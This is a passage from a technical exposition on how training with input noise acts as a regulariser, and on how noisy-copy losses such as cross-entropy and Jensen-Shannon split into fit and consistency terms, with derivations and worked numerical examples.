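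Bishop gave conditions under which the curvature term can be neglected. With unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible network trained on squared error learns the average target at each input, and weak noise shifts its output from that average by an amount of order $\sigma^2$. Individual targets can still be far from the output, but the curvature term averaged over them is also of order $\sigma^2$. The factor $\sigma^2/2$ in front reduces its contribution to order $\sigma^4$. This leaves a penalty on squared first derivatives, which is a form of Tikhonov regularisation.

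The curvature term changes which network function minimises the loss, although Bishop concluded that it does not. The term is close to zero at the minimum, but it varies with the outputs, so including it moves the minimum. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly along a line and the correct output is $\sin x$. Training on noisy inputs with unlimited data learns the average of the sine over the noise, $e^{-\sigma^2/2}\sin x$, or about $(1-\sigma^2/2)\sin x$ for weak noise. Minimising squared error with the Tikhonov penalty gives $\sin x/(1+\sigma^2)$, or about $(1-\sigma^2)\sin x$. Both flatten the wave, but for weak noise the penalty flattens it about twice as much.

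*Staying on the Manifold* (2025) instead assumes that the network fits its training targets exactly. The Tikhonov penalty is then a better guide to the effect of the noise. A large network can usually fit the same targets in many ways, and the curvature term is zero for every exact fit. Weak noise therefore favours the fits with the smallest gradients at the training inputs, and the learned function becomes flat around each input.

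### Softmax cross-entropy

A classifier usually computes a score for each class, called a logit and written $z_k$, and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_k=e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Ballyk and colleagues derive the second-order penalty for any network whose logits have three continuous derivatives. For noise of equal strength in every coordinate, their result can be written as

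$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\Big[\sum_k p_k\,\lVert\nabla z_k-\bar g\rVert^2+\sum_k(p_k-y_k)\,\nabla^2 z_k\Big],\qquad \bar g=\sum_j p_j\nabla z_j,$$

where $y_k$ is one for the correct class and zero for the others.

The gradient penalty is now the variance of the logits' gradients across classes, with each class weighted by its predicted probability. It is never negative and does not depend on the label. The penalty is zero if the network assigns one class a probability of 1. It is also zero if all the logits have the same gradient, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

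The curvature term depends on the label, and it is zero when the predicted probabilities match the label or when the logits are linear functions of the input. Many networks use the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Their logits are made of linear pieces, so the curvature term is zero except at the joins. Noise that carries an input across a join changes the average logit, but the expansion misses this effect. *Shortcut Invariance* uses GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, so that the curvature term can be nonzero.

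### Two classes, with numbers

With two classes, the prediction depends only on the difference between the two logits. Call this difference $g$, so that the probability of the first class is $p=1/(1+e^{-g})$. The gradient penalty becomes

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,p(1-p)\,\lVert\nabla g\rVert^2.$$

Bishop expressed the same penalty in terms of the probability, as $(\sigma^2/2)\,\lVert\nabla p\rVert^2/\big(p(1-p)\big)$. The two agree because $\nabla p=p(1-p)\nabla g$.

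Suppose $g$ is linear in the input with slope 4 and equals 3 at a correctly labelled example. The network gives the correct class a probability of 95.3%, and its clean loss is 0.049. At $\sigma=0.25$ the penalty adds $0.03125\times0.0452\times16\approx0.023$, so the predicted noisy loss is 0.071, compared with an exact average of 0.075. At $\sigma=1$ the expansion predicts 0.41, while the exact average is about 0.64.

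| Logit at the clean input | Slope | Noise level σ | Noisy loss from the expansion | Exact noisy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.071 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 2.69 | 1.75 |
| 6 | 8 | 1 | 0.08 | 1.11 |

The expansion's accuracy depends on the standard deviation of the logit under noise, $\sigma\lVert\nabla g\rVert$. At $\sigma=0.25$ this is 1, and the logit almost never changes sign. At $\sigma=1$ it is 4, and the logit falls below zero in 22.7% of draws, where the classification is wrong and the loss can be large. The expansion underestimates the penalty in this case because it uses only the curvature of the loss at a logit of 3, which is 0.045, compared with 0.25 at the decision boundary. At a logit of zero it overestimates the penalty, because the curvature is highest there and falls on both sides.

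In *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, Wager, Wang and Liang (2013) found the same pattern for logistic regression, a two-class classifier whose logit is linear in the input. Their second-order approximation was generally very accurate, but too high for probabilities near one half and too low for very confident predictions. They also compared it with the exact penalty while training a text classifier on 1,000 examples with about 22,000 features. This experiment used dropout noise, which sets randomly chosen features to zero, rather than Gaussian noise. The approximation was accurate for most of training and became slightly less accurate as the predictions grew very confident.

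The gradient penalty shrinks on confident examples because its factor $p(1-p)$ falls from 0.25 at a logit of 0 to 0.045 at 3 and 0.0025 at 6. For equal slopes, examples near the decision boundary contribute most of the penalty. Wager and colleagues point out that the penalty therefore favours confident predictions as well as small weights.

The second-order penalty can fade even as the exact noisy loss grows. Doubling all the weights of the example classifier raises its logit from 3 to 6 and its slope from 4 to 8. At $\sigma=1$, the expansion predicts that this lowers the noisy loss from 0.41 to 0.08, but the exact loss rises from 0.64 to 1.11. Noise still pushes the input across the boundary in 22.7% of draws, and the larger weights make the classifier more confident in those wrong answers. Noise training therefore limits the size of the weights in this case, whereas minimizing the second-order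 approximation would increase them.

Confidence also affects the curvature term. For a correctly labelled example of the first class, this term is $-(1-p)\nabla^2 g$, and the gradient penalty inside the same brackets is $p(1-p)\lVert\nabla g\rVert^2$. Both shrink in proportion to $1-p$ as the network becomes certain. Ballyk and colleagues say that the gradient penalty alone becomes a more precise approximation as the model converges, which is true of the absolute error. However, the curvature term need not become small relative to the gradient penalty unless the logit is also nearly linear.

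For logistic regression, the noise penalty does not depend on the label at any noise level. The cross-entropy is $\ln(1+e^g)-yg$, where the label $y$ is one or zero and the logit $g$ is linear in the input. Zero-mean noise leaves the average of $g$ unchanged, so it affects only the average of $\ln(1+e^g)$, which does not involve $y$. Wager and colleagues prove this for generalised linear models, a wider class that also includes linear regression. The penalty can therefore be estimated from unlabelled inputs. They did this with dropout noise and improved the classification of film reviews. Noise can change a neural network's average logit, but the network's loss still splits exactly into a fit term and a consistency term.

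### Averaged features and penalised variance

The curvature term appears because the expansion starts from the network's output on the clean input. Dao, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *A Kernel Theory of Modern Data Augmentation*, start from the average output over the altered copies instead. They study kernel classifiers, which compute a weighted sum $w^{\top}\phi(x)$ of fixed features $\phi(x)$, trained with a smooth convex loss $\ell$. If $\psi(x)$ is the average of the features over copies of $x$, the second-order approximation to the loss on one example is

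$$\ell\big(w^{\top}\psi(x);\,y\big)+\tfrac12\,\ell''\big(w^{\top}\psi(x)\big)\,\mathrm{Var}\big(w^{\top}\phi(x+\delta)\big).$$

Training on noisy copies therefore replaces each feature with its average over the noise and penalises the variance of the output between copies. For logistic and linear regression, the second derivative $\ell''$ does not depend on the label, so neither does the variance penalty. The averaging can matter as much as the variance penalty. Gaussian noise multiplies a feature of the form $\cos(\omega x)$ by $e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2}$ on average. At $\sigma=0.5$, a feature with $\omega=1$ keeps 88% of its amplitude and one with $\omega=5$ keeps 4%.

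The analysis covers any random change to the input, including crops and rotations, that alters the features only slightly. It does not cover a neural network that learns its features during training, because the noise would also affect which features the network learns.

Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, treat networks that do learn their features. They add Gaussian noise to the input and to every later layer except the output. Their main theorem, which assumes smooth functions, splits the average increase in the loss into a remainder and

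$$R=\frac12\sum_{k}\sigma_k^2\,\mathrm{tr}\big(J_k^{\top}H_L J_k\big),$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the noise level at layer $k$, $J_k$ contains the derivatives of the final outputs with respect to that layer, and $H_L$ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. Noise on the input alone gives the $k=0$ term, which is the gradient penalty derived above. The remainder contains everything else, including the network's own curvature.

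The theorem does not guarantee that the remainder is small, so Camuto and colleagues measured it. In six-layer networks with 256 units per layer, $R$ was larger than the remainder for every batch they tested at random initial weights, with noise variances from 0.1 to 4. It stayed larger during the first 100 training steps. These measurements do not show how the two compare late in training, when predictions are confident and the second-order approximation is weakest. In a more direct test on photographs of house numbers, networks trained with $R$ instead of noise had almost the same test loss throughout training as networks trained with noise of variance 0.1.

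Camuto and colleagues also relate the penalty to frequency. The gradient of a wave is proportional to its frequency, so a penalty on squared gradients is largest for the parts of the function that oscillate rapidly with the input. In their experiments, networks trained with noise had wider margins between classes, and their predicted probabilities better matched how often their answers were right.

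### Linear models and ridge regularisation

For a linear model with squared error, the expansion has no error at all. If the rows of $X$ are $n$ training inputs, $N$ is the noise and $\theta$ contains the weights, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert(X+N)\theta-y\rVert^2=\lVert X\theta-y\rVert^2+n\sigma^2\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

This is ridge regression, which penalises the squared size of the weights. *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation* (Lin, Kaushik and colleagues, 2022) uses this equivalence to bound the test error of linear models trained with squared error, both when there are more examples than input coordinates and when there are fewer. Ridge regression reduces variance, meaning the learned weights depend less on the particular training sample, but it adds bias by pulling the weights towards zero. When there are more input coordinates than examples, the added bias can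 outweigh the reduction in variance, and strong noise then increases the error.

Classification tolerates this bias better than regression, because halving every weight halves the output without changing its sign. For Gaussian inputs with one informative feature, Lin and colleagues use the formula

$$\text{error}=\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\frac{S}{C}.$$

Here $S$ is the learned weight on the informative feature and $C$ is the combined size of the weights on all the others, with each weight scaled by its feature's standard deviation. Only the ratio between $S$ and $C$ matters. In the simulations, regression needed a carefully chosen noise level, while classification performed well over a wide range.

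Lin and colleagues also analyse harm from distribution shift, but they use the term for alterations whose average differs from the original input, such as randomly setting coordinates to zero without rescaling the rest. Their bound for regression has two extra factors for such alterations, and both disappear when the average equals the original, as with Gaussian noise. The classifier that is optimal on clean inputs can still conflict with the one that is optimal on noisy inputs, and in a linear model this conflict appears as ridge bias. Clipping noisy pixels to the range from 0 to 1 would shift the average again. At $\sigma=0.25$, a white pixel with value 1 would average 0.90.

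*On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training* (Dhifallah and Lu, 2021) extends the ridge result to a two-layer network whose first layer has fixed random weights. Noise changes the effective activation function and adds a weighted ridge penalty, $\tfrac12 w^{\top}Rw$, to the training loss for the second-layer weights $w$. The matrix $R$ depends on the first layer, the activation function and the noise level. The result applies to Gaussian inputs and squared error, in the limit where the numbers of examples, inputs and hidden units grow in proportion and the number of noisy copies per example also becomes large. It also relies on an unproved conjecture that the hidden units behave like Gaussian variables. The paper's simulations closely match the predictions, in one case with 180 copies per example.

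Noise can stop acting as ridge regularisation when each example has only a few fixed noisy copies. The test error of a linear model trained without a penalty peaks when the number of inputs $d$ is close to the number of examples $n$, because the model can then only just fit the training data and needs very large weights to do so. Huang, Orbanz and Austern (2022), in *Data Augmentation in the Underparameterized and Overparameterized Regimes*, prove that $k$ altered copies of each example replace this peak with one near $d=nk$.

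Noise training avoids this because it draws new noise at every step. *On gradient descent training under data augmentation with on-line noisy copies* (Hagiwara, 2022) shows that, for linear regression, gradient descent with fresh noise approximately follows the path of ridge regression, regardless of the number of input variables. In the paper's experiment, fixed noisy copies had a similar effect when examples outnumbered input variables, but not when there were fewer examples than input variables, because the model then overfitted the particular noise in the copies.

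### From smoothness to clean accuracy

Ridge regression makes the effect of sample size easy to calculate. Suppose a linear model has 100 uncorrelated inputs, each with variance 1, and the squared true weights add up to 1. The training targets contain random errors with variance 1. Noise with $\sigma^2=0.5$ multiplies each learned weight by $1/(1+0.5)=2/3$. The average squared error of the model's predictions, compared with the true function, is then

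$$\underbrace{\left(\tfrac13\right)^2}_{\text{bias}}+\underbrace{\left(\tfrac23\right)^2\frac{100}{n}}_{\text{variance}}.$$

Noise reduces this error from 0.50 to 0.33 with 200 training examples, but raises it from 0.005 to 0.113 with 20,000. Noise adds the same bias in both cases, but the larger sample leaves almost no variance to remove. The best noise variance for this problem is $100/n$, which is 0.5 for the smaller sample and 0.005 for the larger.

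A flexible network that overfits behaves like the model with 200 examples. It fits the training labels by changing its output sharply between neighbouring inputs, and the penalty increases the loss when the output changes this way. This is consistent with the result of Ballyk and colleagues, who had 12,000 recordings of one person imagining spoken digits. Adding artificial eye and heart signals, together with averaging over ten recordings, raised a small network's accuracy by 4.7 percentage points over training on the real data alone. But their test recordings contained real eye and heart signals, so part of the gain may have come from making the training inputs more like the test inputs.

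The penalty can also suppress changes in the output that accurate classification depends on. In the earlier example, a large feature (±5) is right 90% of the time and a small one (±0.1) is always right. Ordinary linear regression on labels of −1 and +1 gives the small feature a weight of 10 and the large one a weight of zero, for a clean accuracy of 100%. Because a weight of 10 is a steep slope, noise with $\sigma=0.5$ would add $0.25\times10^2=25$ to the mean squared error. With that noise, the best weights are 0.156 on the large feature and 0.144 on the small one. The large feature then contributes ±0.78 to the output and the small one only ±0.014, so the large feature determines the predicted class and clean accuracy falls to 90%.

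Clean accuracy fell because the penalty shrank the small feature's contribution far more than the large one's. Shrinking all the weights by the same factor would not have changed any predictions. More data would not restore the lost accuracy, since the calculation already assumes unlimited data.

Strong noise can affect the learning process as well as the final solution. *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (2025) finds that, under its assumptions, sufficiently strong Gaussian noise changes the gradient used to adjust a network's inner weights. The parts of that gradient aligned with the main structure of the data become small compared with the rest. Either effect could cause the underfitting that Zheng and colleagues suspected. If a network already underfits, a smoothness penalty further restricts the functions available to it and has little overfitting to reduce.

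## How divergence losses split into fit and consistency

A classifier can get a noisy input wrong because it already gets the clean input wrong, or because the noise changes its answer. Comparing the answers on each clean input and a noisy copy of it gives an exact relation between the two error rates:

$$\text{noisy error}=\text{clean error}+P(\text{right on clean, wrong on noisy})-P(\text{wrong on clean, right on noisy}).$$

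The error rate with noise minus the error rate without it equals the share of inputs where noise changes a correct prediction to a wrong one, minus the share where it does the reverse. Inputs that the classifier gets wrong both with and without noise count towards both error rates, so they cancel.

In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Zhang and colleagues, noise turns a correct answer into a wrong one on 2.8% of test images for the adversarially trained network and 7.3% for the noise-trained network. The noise-trained network still has a lower total error after adding errors on clean images, because it makes far fewer of those. The published scores leave out wrong answers that noise corrects, and including them would lower both totals.

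We cannot combine the broken and repaired answers into a measure of consistency that ignores the labels. If noise changes an answer from "cat" to "dog", it breaks the answer when the picture shows a cat and repairs it when the picture shows a dog. With two classes, the two probabilities add up to the rate at which noise changes the answer, but the formula uses their difference. A label-free consistency term therefore gives only a bound: the noisy error is at most the clean error plus the rate of changed answers. By contrast, the average cross-entropy over the noise splits exactly into terms, only one of which involves the label.

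### Cross-entropy and the geometric mean

Fix one input and let $F$ be the network's prediction on a noisy copy, so that $F$ varies with the noise. Average the logarithm of each class's probability over the noise, undo the logarithm, and rescale so that the results add up to one:

$$G_k=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\big(\mathbb{E}\ln F_k\big),\qquad Z=\sum_k\exp\big(\mathbb{E}\ln F_k\big).$$

$G$ is the normalised geometric mean of the noisy predictions. Rearranging its definition gives $-\mathbb{E}\ln F_k=-\ln G_k-\ln Z$ for every class $k$. Weighting this by the label probabilities $y_k$ and adding $\sum_k y_k\ln y_k$ to both sides gives

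$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(y\,\|\,F)=\mathrm{KL}(y\,\|\,G)-\ln Z.$$

This holds for any distribution $y$, including $G$ itself. Setting $y=G$ makes the first term on the right zero, so $-\ln Z=\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(G\,\|\,F)$. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(y\,\|\,F)=\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(y\,\|\,G)}_{\text{fit}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(G\,\|\,F)}_{\text{consistency}}.$$

For an ordinary one-class label, the left side is the noise-training loss on this input. The consistency term contains no label. It is zero only when the network makes the same prediction on practically every noisy copy, and positive otherwise. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) credits the split to a 1998 paper by Heskes. In Heskes's paper, the randomness comes from the choice of training set, but the algebra is the same for input noise.

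Suppose a two-class classifier assigns the true class a probability of 0.9 on one noisy copy and 0.5 on another, and the two copies are equally likely. The average cross-entropy is $(0.105+0.693)/2\approx0.399$. The geometric means are $\sqrt{0.9\times0.5}\approx0.671$ for the true class and $\sqrt{0.1\times0.5}\approx0.224$ for the other. They add up to $Z\approx0.894$, so $G=(0.75,\,0.25)$. The fit term is $-\ln0.75\approx0.288$ and the consistency term is $-\ln0.894\approx0.112$. Their sum equals the average cross-entropy, apart from rounding.

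If the other class were correct, the fit term would rise to $-\ln0.25\approx1.386$, the consistency term would stay at 0.112, and the average loss would be 1.498. With the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, $(0.7,\,0.3)$, the gap between the average loss and the mean's cross-entropy changes with the label. It is 0.043 under the first label and 0.294 under the second. Wood and colleagues prove in general that this gap depends on the label.

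The geometric mean is easier to picture in terms of logits: $G$ is exactly what softmax gives when applied to the average logits. In the example, the difference between the two logits is $\ln 9$ for one copy and zero for the other, so the average is $\ln3$, which corresponds to a probability of 0.75. The consistency term becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\ln\sum_k e^{z_k}-\ln\sum_k e^{\mathbb{E}z_k},$$

where $z_k$ are the logits on a noisy copy. If the logits are linear in the input, zero-mean noise leaves their averages equal to the clean logits. The fit term is then the clean loss, and the consistency term is the entire extra loss due to noise, at any noise level. For weak noise, it reduces to the gradient penalty.

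The two-class linear example with logit 3 and slope 4 shows how the terms move against each other. At $\sigma=1$, multiplying all the weights by a common factor gives these losses:

| Factor on the weights | Fit term | Consistency term | Average noisy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.25 | 0.387 | 0.101 | 0.488 |
| 0.5 | 0.201 | 0.282 | 0.483 |
| 1 | 0.049 | 0.596 | 0.645 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 1.108 | 1.111 |

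Larger weights bring the averaged prediction closer to the label but make the noisy predictions differ more. Of the factors in the table, 0.5 gives the lowest total. If the loss counted the consistency term twice, the smaller factor of 0.25 would give the lowest total instead.

Noise training fixes the weights of the fit and consistency terms at 1, so their balance can't be adjusted. It also never computes the two terms separately. A typical program draws one noisy copy of each input per step, and measuring disagreement between predictions requires at least two. The split applies to the loss averaged over many draws.

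Measuring the two terms from only a few copies overestimates the fit term and underestimates the consistency term. The two errors are equal in size on average, so the total is still right. This follows from a result in Adlam, Gupta and colleagues (2022), *Understanding the bias-variance tradeoff of Bregman divergences*, about experiments that can observe only one draw of some source of randomness, which here is the choice of copies. For squared error, the disagreement measured from $n$ independent copies is on average $(n-1)/n$ of the true disagreement, or half of it with two copies.

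Research on ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models, rearranges the same equation so that the loss of the combined prediction $G$ equals the members' average loss minus their disagreement. In the example, combining the two predictions lowers the loss from an average of 0.399 to 0.288. If the average loss stays the same, more disagreement lowers the combined loss. However, the review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) warns that changes meant to increase diversity often alter the other parts of the loss too, so the combined loss can rise or fall.

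### The generalised Jensen-Shannon loss

Englesson and Azizpour (2021), in *Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels*, start from a different loss, the Jensen-Shannon divergence among the label and several predictions. They give the label $y$ a weight $\pi_1$ and divide the remaining weight equally among the predictions $p_2,\dots,p_M$ on randomly altered copies of one input. With $H$ for entropy, the divergence is

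$$D=H\Big(\pi_1y+\sum_{j\ge2}\pi_jp_j\Big)-\pi_1H(y)-\sum_{j\ge2}\pi_jH(p_j).$$

Their Proposition 2 splits it in two. Let $\bar p$ be the average of the predictions, so that the mixture inside the first entropy is $\pi_1y+(1-\pi_1)\bar p$. Subtracting and adding $(1-\pi_1)H(\bar p)$ gives

$$\begin{aligned}D={}&\underbrace{H\big(\pi_1y+(1-\pi_1)\bar p\big)-\pi_1H(y)-(1-\pi_1)H(\bar p)}_{\text{fit}}\\&+(1-\pi_1)\underbrace{\Big[H(\bar p)-\sum_{j\ge2}\frac{\pi_j}{1-\pi_1}H(p_j)\Big]}_{\text{disagreement}}.\end{aligned}$$

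The first line is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the label and the arithmetic mean of the predictions. The square bracket is the Jensen-Shannon divergence among the predictions alone. Englesson and Azizpour state the result for one-class labels, but this derivation also works for labels spread over several classes.

With weights of 1/3 for the label and each of the two predictions, 0.9 and 0.5, the overall mixture is $(0.8,\,0.2)$, with entropy 0.500. The label has zero entropy and the two predictions contribute $(0.325+0.693)/3\approx0.339$, so $D\approx0.161$. The average prediction is $(0.7,\,0.3)$, and its divergence from the label is 0.093. The predictions diverge from each other by 0.102, or 0.068 after multiplying by the factor of 2/3. Consistency makes up 42% of this loss, compared with 28% of the average cross-entropy for the same predictions.

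Englesson and Azizpour designed the loss for training data in which some labels are wrong. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a confident prediction that contradicts a wrong label produces a very large loss, and the network eventually learns the mistake. In *Consistency Regularization Can Improve Robustness to Label Noise* (2021), they also observed that as a network learned wrong labels, its predictions became less consistent under small image changes, especially around the mislabelled examples. Penalising inconsistent predictions should therefore make those labels harder to memorise.

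Dividing the loss by $-(1-\pi_1)\ln(1-\pi_1)$ keeps it on a useful scale as $\pi_1$ varies. With a single prediction, the scaled loss approaches cross-entropy as $\pi_1$ approaches zero. As $\pi_1$ approaches one, it approaches half the sum of absolute errors, which for a one-class label equals one minus the probability of that class. The choice of $\pi_1$ controls how strongly training reacts to an improbable label. When the labelled class has a probability of 0.01, raising that probability reduces cross-entropy at a rate of 100, the absolute-error loss at a rate of 1, and the scaled loss with $\pi_1=0.5$ at a rate of about 6.7.

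With several predictions, $\pi_1$ also changes the balance between the terms. After division by the scaling factor, the disagreement among the predictions has a weight of $-1/\ln(1-\pi_1)$ relative to the fit term, which is about 9.5 at $\pi_1=0.1$, 1.4 at 0.5 and 0.43 at 0.9. The fit term itself moves from cross-entropy to absolute error as $\pi_1$ increases, so two losses with different values of $\pi_1$ differ in both their fit term and their consistency weight.

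Englesson and Azizpour tested the role of consistency on CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, after changing the labels at a noise rate of 40%. Validation accuracy was 71.0% using the loss with a single prediction, 68.7% using the average of two predictions without the consistency term, and 74.3% using the full loss. The drop to 68.7% makes sense if disagreement matters, because a loss on the average can be low even when one prediction is bad, if the other makes up for it. Losses on separate copies usually penalise such differences, even without an explicit consistency term.

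Their results without wrong labels are more relevant to clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, cross-entropy reached 77.60%, the single-prediction loss 77.95% and the full loss 79.27%. On CIFAR-10, all three scored between 95.77% and 95.91%. A consistency term can thus raise clean accuracy, or at least not lower it. However, these experiments created copies through image alterations such as blanking out a patch, which suit photographs better than heavy Gaussian noise does. The full loss also used two copies of each image per step.

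### Which losses split exactly

Squared error has the simplest exact split. If $\bar f$ is the average output over the noise, then

$$\mathbb{E}(f-y)^2=(\bar f-y)^2+\mathbb{E}(f-\bar f)^2.$$

The cross term vanishes because $f-\bar f$ averages to zero. For the probability of the true class in the running example, the split gives $0.13=0.09+0.04$.

KL divergence also splits when the prediction comes first and the label second, but the right average is then the arithmetic mean $\bar F$:

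$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(F\,\|\,y)=\mathrm{KL}(\bar F\,\|\,y)+\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(F\,\|\,\bar F).$$

The last term is the Jensen-Shannon divergence among the predictions, which was 0.102 in the example. This direction needs a softened label, since a one-class label would make the divergence between the predictions and the label infinite. With a label of $(0.95,\,0.05)$, the split is $0.426=0.324+0.102$.

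Squared error and KL divergence are both Bregman divergences. Such a divergence starts from a strictly convex function $A$ and measures how far $A$ at one point lies above the tangent plane drawn at another:

$$D_A(t\,\|\,f)=A(t)-A(f)-\nabla A(f)\cdot(t-f).$$

Taking $A$ as the squared length gives squared error, and taking $A(p)=\sum_kp_k\ln p_k$ gives KL divergence. Pfau (2025), in *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences*, gives a short proof that all of them split. Choose a central prediction $c$ whose gradient equals the average gradient, $\nabla A(c)=\mathbb{E}\nabla A(F)$. Subtracting the average divergence from $c$ from the average divergence from the label $t$ removes every term that depends only on $F$:

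$$\mathbb{E}D_A(t\,\|\,F)-\mathbb{E}D_A(c\,\|\,F)=A(t)-A(c)-\nabla A(c)\cdot(t-c)=D_A(t\,\|\,c).$$

Moving the second term to the right-hand side gives fit plus consistency. With the arguments in the opposite order, $c$ is always the ordinary mean. Pfau first posted this derivation online in 2013 and presents it as a clear derivation of a known result.

Adlam and colleagues describe the central prediction as an average taken in different coordinates. To compute it, one converts each prediction to its gradient, averages the gradients, and converts the result back. For squared error, the gradient is proportional to the prediction, so the central prediction is the ordinary average. For KL divergence, the gradient is the logarithm of the prediction plus a constant, so the central prediction is a geometric mean, rescaled to add up to one. The rescaling shifts every logarithm by the same amount,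 which does not affect the proof because the entries of $t-c$ add up to zero.

Hardly any other loss splits this way. Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, considers continuous, nonnegative losses that are zero only when the prediction equals the label. Heskes proves that if the average loss always equals the loss of some central prediction plus a term that does not depend on the label, then the loss must be a Bregman divergence, possibly after an invertible change of variables.

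The proof moves two predictions slightly while keeping the central prediction fixed. The fit term then stays the same, so for every label, the average loss must change by the same amount as the disagreement. This forces the mixed second derivative of the loss to factor into a part that depends on the label and a part that depends on the prediction.

The condition rules out absolute error and the count of wrong answers, which is why the error rates at the start need a term that depends on the labels. The only symmetric losses that satisfy it are squared distances, again up to a change of variables. For classifiers, a change of variables does not always preserve the split. Heskes shows that a family of divergences between the two directions of KL splits exactly for unrestricted positive numbers but not for probabilities, which must sum to one.

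The Jensen-Shannon divergence between a label and a single prediction also fails the test. With two classes, let $t$ and $f$ be the probabilities that the label and the prediction give to the first class, and let $u=(t+f)/2$. For equal weights, the mixed second derivative is $-1/(4u(1-u))$, which does not factor. The split by Englesson and Azizpour is consistent with this because their loss is one joint divergence among the label and all the predictions, not an average of separate losses.

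### Divergences that give only an inequality

KL and Jensen-Shannon divergence belong to another large family, the f-divergences. Jamoussi and Kountouris (2026), in *Explaining f-Divergence-Based Regularization via Local Curvature and Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, define them for a convex function $\phi$ with $\phi(1)=0$. For a finite list of classes, the definition is

$$D_\phi(y\,\|\,F)=\sum_kF_k\,\phi\!\left(\frac{y_k}{F_k}\right).$$

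Each term is convex in $F_k$, since its second derivative is $(y_k^2/F_k^3)\,\phi''(y_k/F_k)$ when $\phi$ is smooth, and this is never negative. Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average, then gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,D_\phi(y\,\|\,F)\;\ge\;D_\phi(y\,\|\,\bar F).$$

For a general f-divergence, we therefore know only that the loss from training on separate noisy copies is at least as large as the loss from training on their arithmetic mean. The gap usually depends on the label, as the cross-entropy values of 0.043 and 0.294 showed.

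The gap can be zero even when the predictions disagree. For $\phi(u)=|u-1|/2$, the divergence from a one-class label is one minus the probability of the labelled class. If the classifier gives that class a probability of 0.9 on one noisy copy of an input and 0.5 on another, the average loss is 0.3, the same as if it gave 0.7 on both. Minimising this loss on noisy inputs therefore encourages the predictions to agree only by raising the probability of the labelled class.

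A training method can avoid the problem by adding a consistency term of its own. Jamoussi and Kountouris study losses with a term $\lambda D_\phi(P\,\|\,Q)$, where $P$ is the prediction on the original input and $Q$ the prediction on a perturbed copy. The choice of divergence matters little when the two are close. If they differ by a small amount $\varepsilon_k$ in each class, every sufficiently smooth f-divergence is approximately

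$$\frac{\phi''(1)}{2}\sum_k\frac{\varepsilon_k^2}{P_k}.$$

Switching between such divergences then has about the same effect as changing $\lambda$. The factor $\phi''(1)/2$ is 1/2 for KL divergence and 1/8 for the equally weighted Jensen-Shannon divergence, so $\lambda=4$ with Jensen-Shannon acts like $\lambda=1$ with KL. Jamoussi and Kountouris also vary the weights in the Jensen-Shannon divergence, giving the two predictions weights $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$. The factor becomes $\alpha(1-\alpha)/2$, which is largest when the weights are equal. On four benchmark datasets, accuracy was consistently best near equal weights. Changing $\alpha$ changes the penalty's strength as well as its symmetry, so the strength may account for this result.

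For two slightly different noisy copies, the consistency term of cross-entropy and the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the copies agree to second order. They are still close, at 0.112 and 0.102, when the model gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on one copy and 0.5 on the other. But when those probabilities are 0.999 and 0.001, the cross-entropy term is 2.76, while the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.685, just below its maximum of 0.693. Cross-entropy therefore puts far more weight on the few inputs where noise reverses a confident prediction.

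### Agreement without accuracy

If a network ignores its input, its predictions never disagree. With ten equally common classes, predicting 10% for every class gives a consistency term of zero and a fit term of $\ln10\approx2.303$. Many networks start training close to this state. To learn, they have to make different predictions for different inputs, and noise that blurs the difference between those inputs will then usually produce some disagreement.

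The fit and consistency terms need not conflict. A network that confidently predicts the correct class on every noisy copy makes both nearly zero. This is possible if noise rarely makes inputs from different classes look alike. When the noisy inputs overlap, the network may have to lose some accuracy on rare classes. In the earlier example of a rare class B between two common groups of class A, predicting A with 90% probability everywhere gives a loss of 0.325. All of this loss is in the fit term because the predictions are perfectly consistent, but the network misclassifies every B input.

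Englesson and Azizpour report a possible case of this conflict in trained networks. Using two predictions per image instead of one raised validation accuracy on CIFAR-100 at every rate of wrong labels. Adding more predictions helped only at the lower rates and reduced accuracy at 60%. With more predictions, the consistency term includes more of the disagreement among them, so it grows even though its weight stays the same. Englesson and Azizpour conjecture that when few labels are correct, keeping predictions near uniform is easier than fitting the classes, but they did not test this separately.

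The fit term has a limitation of its own for clean accuracy: it compares the label with the average noisy prediction, and the clean prediction appears nowhere in the loss. One can use the clean prediction as the reference instead, which gives the exact equation

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln F_y(x+\delta)\big]=-\ln F_y(x)+\mathbb{E}\ln\frac{F_y(x)}{F_y(x+\delta)}.$$

But the last term depends on the label and can be negative, just like the correction in the formula for error rates. Suppose the classifier again assigns the true class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 on the noisy copies, so that the noisy loss is 0.399 regardless of its prediction on the clean input. If it assigns the true class 0.8 on the clean input, the clean loss is 0.223 and the remainder is 0.176. If it assigns 0.55, the clean loss is 0.598 and the remainder is −0.199.

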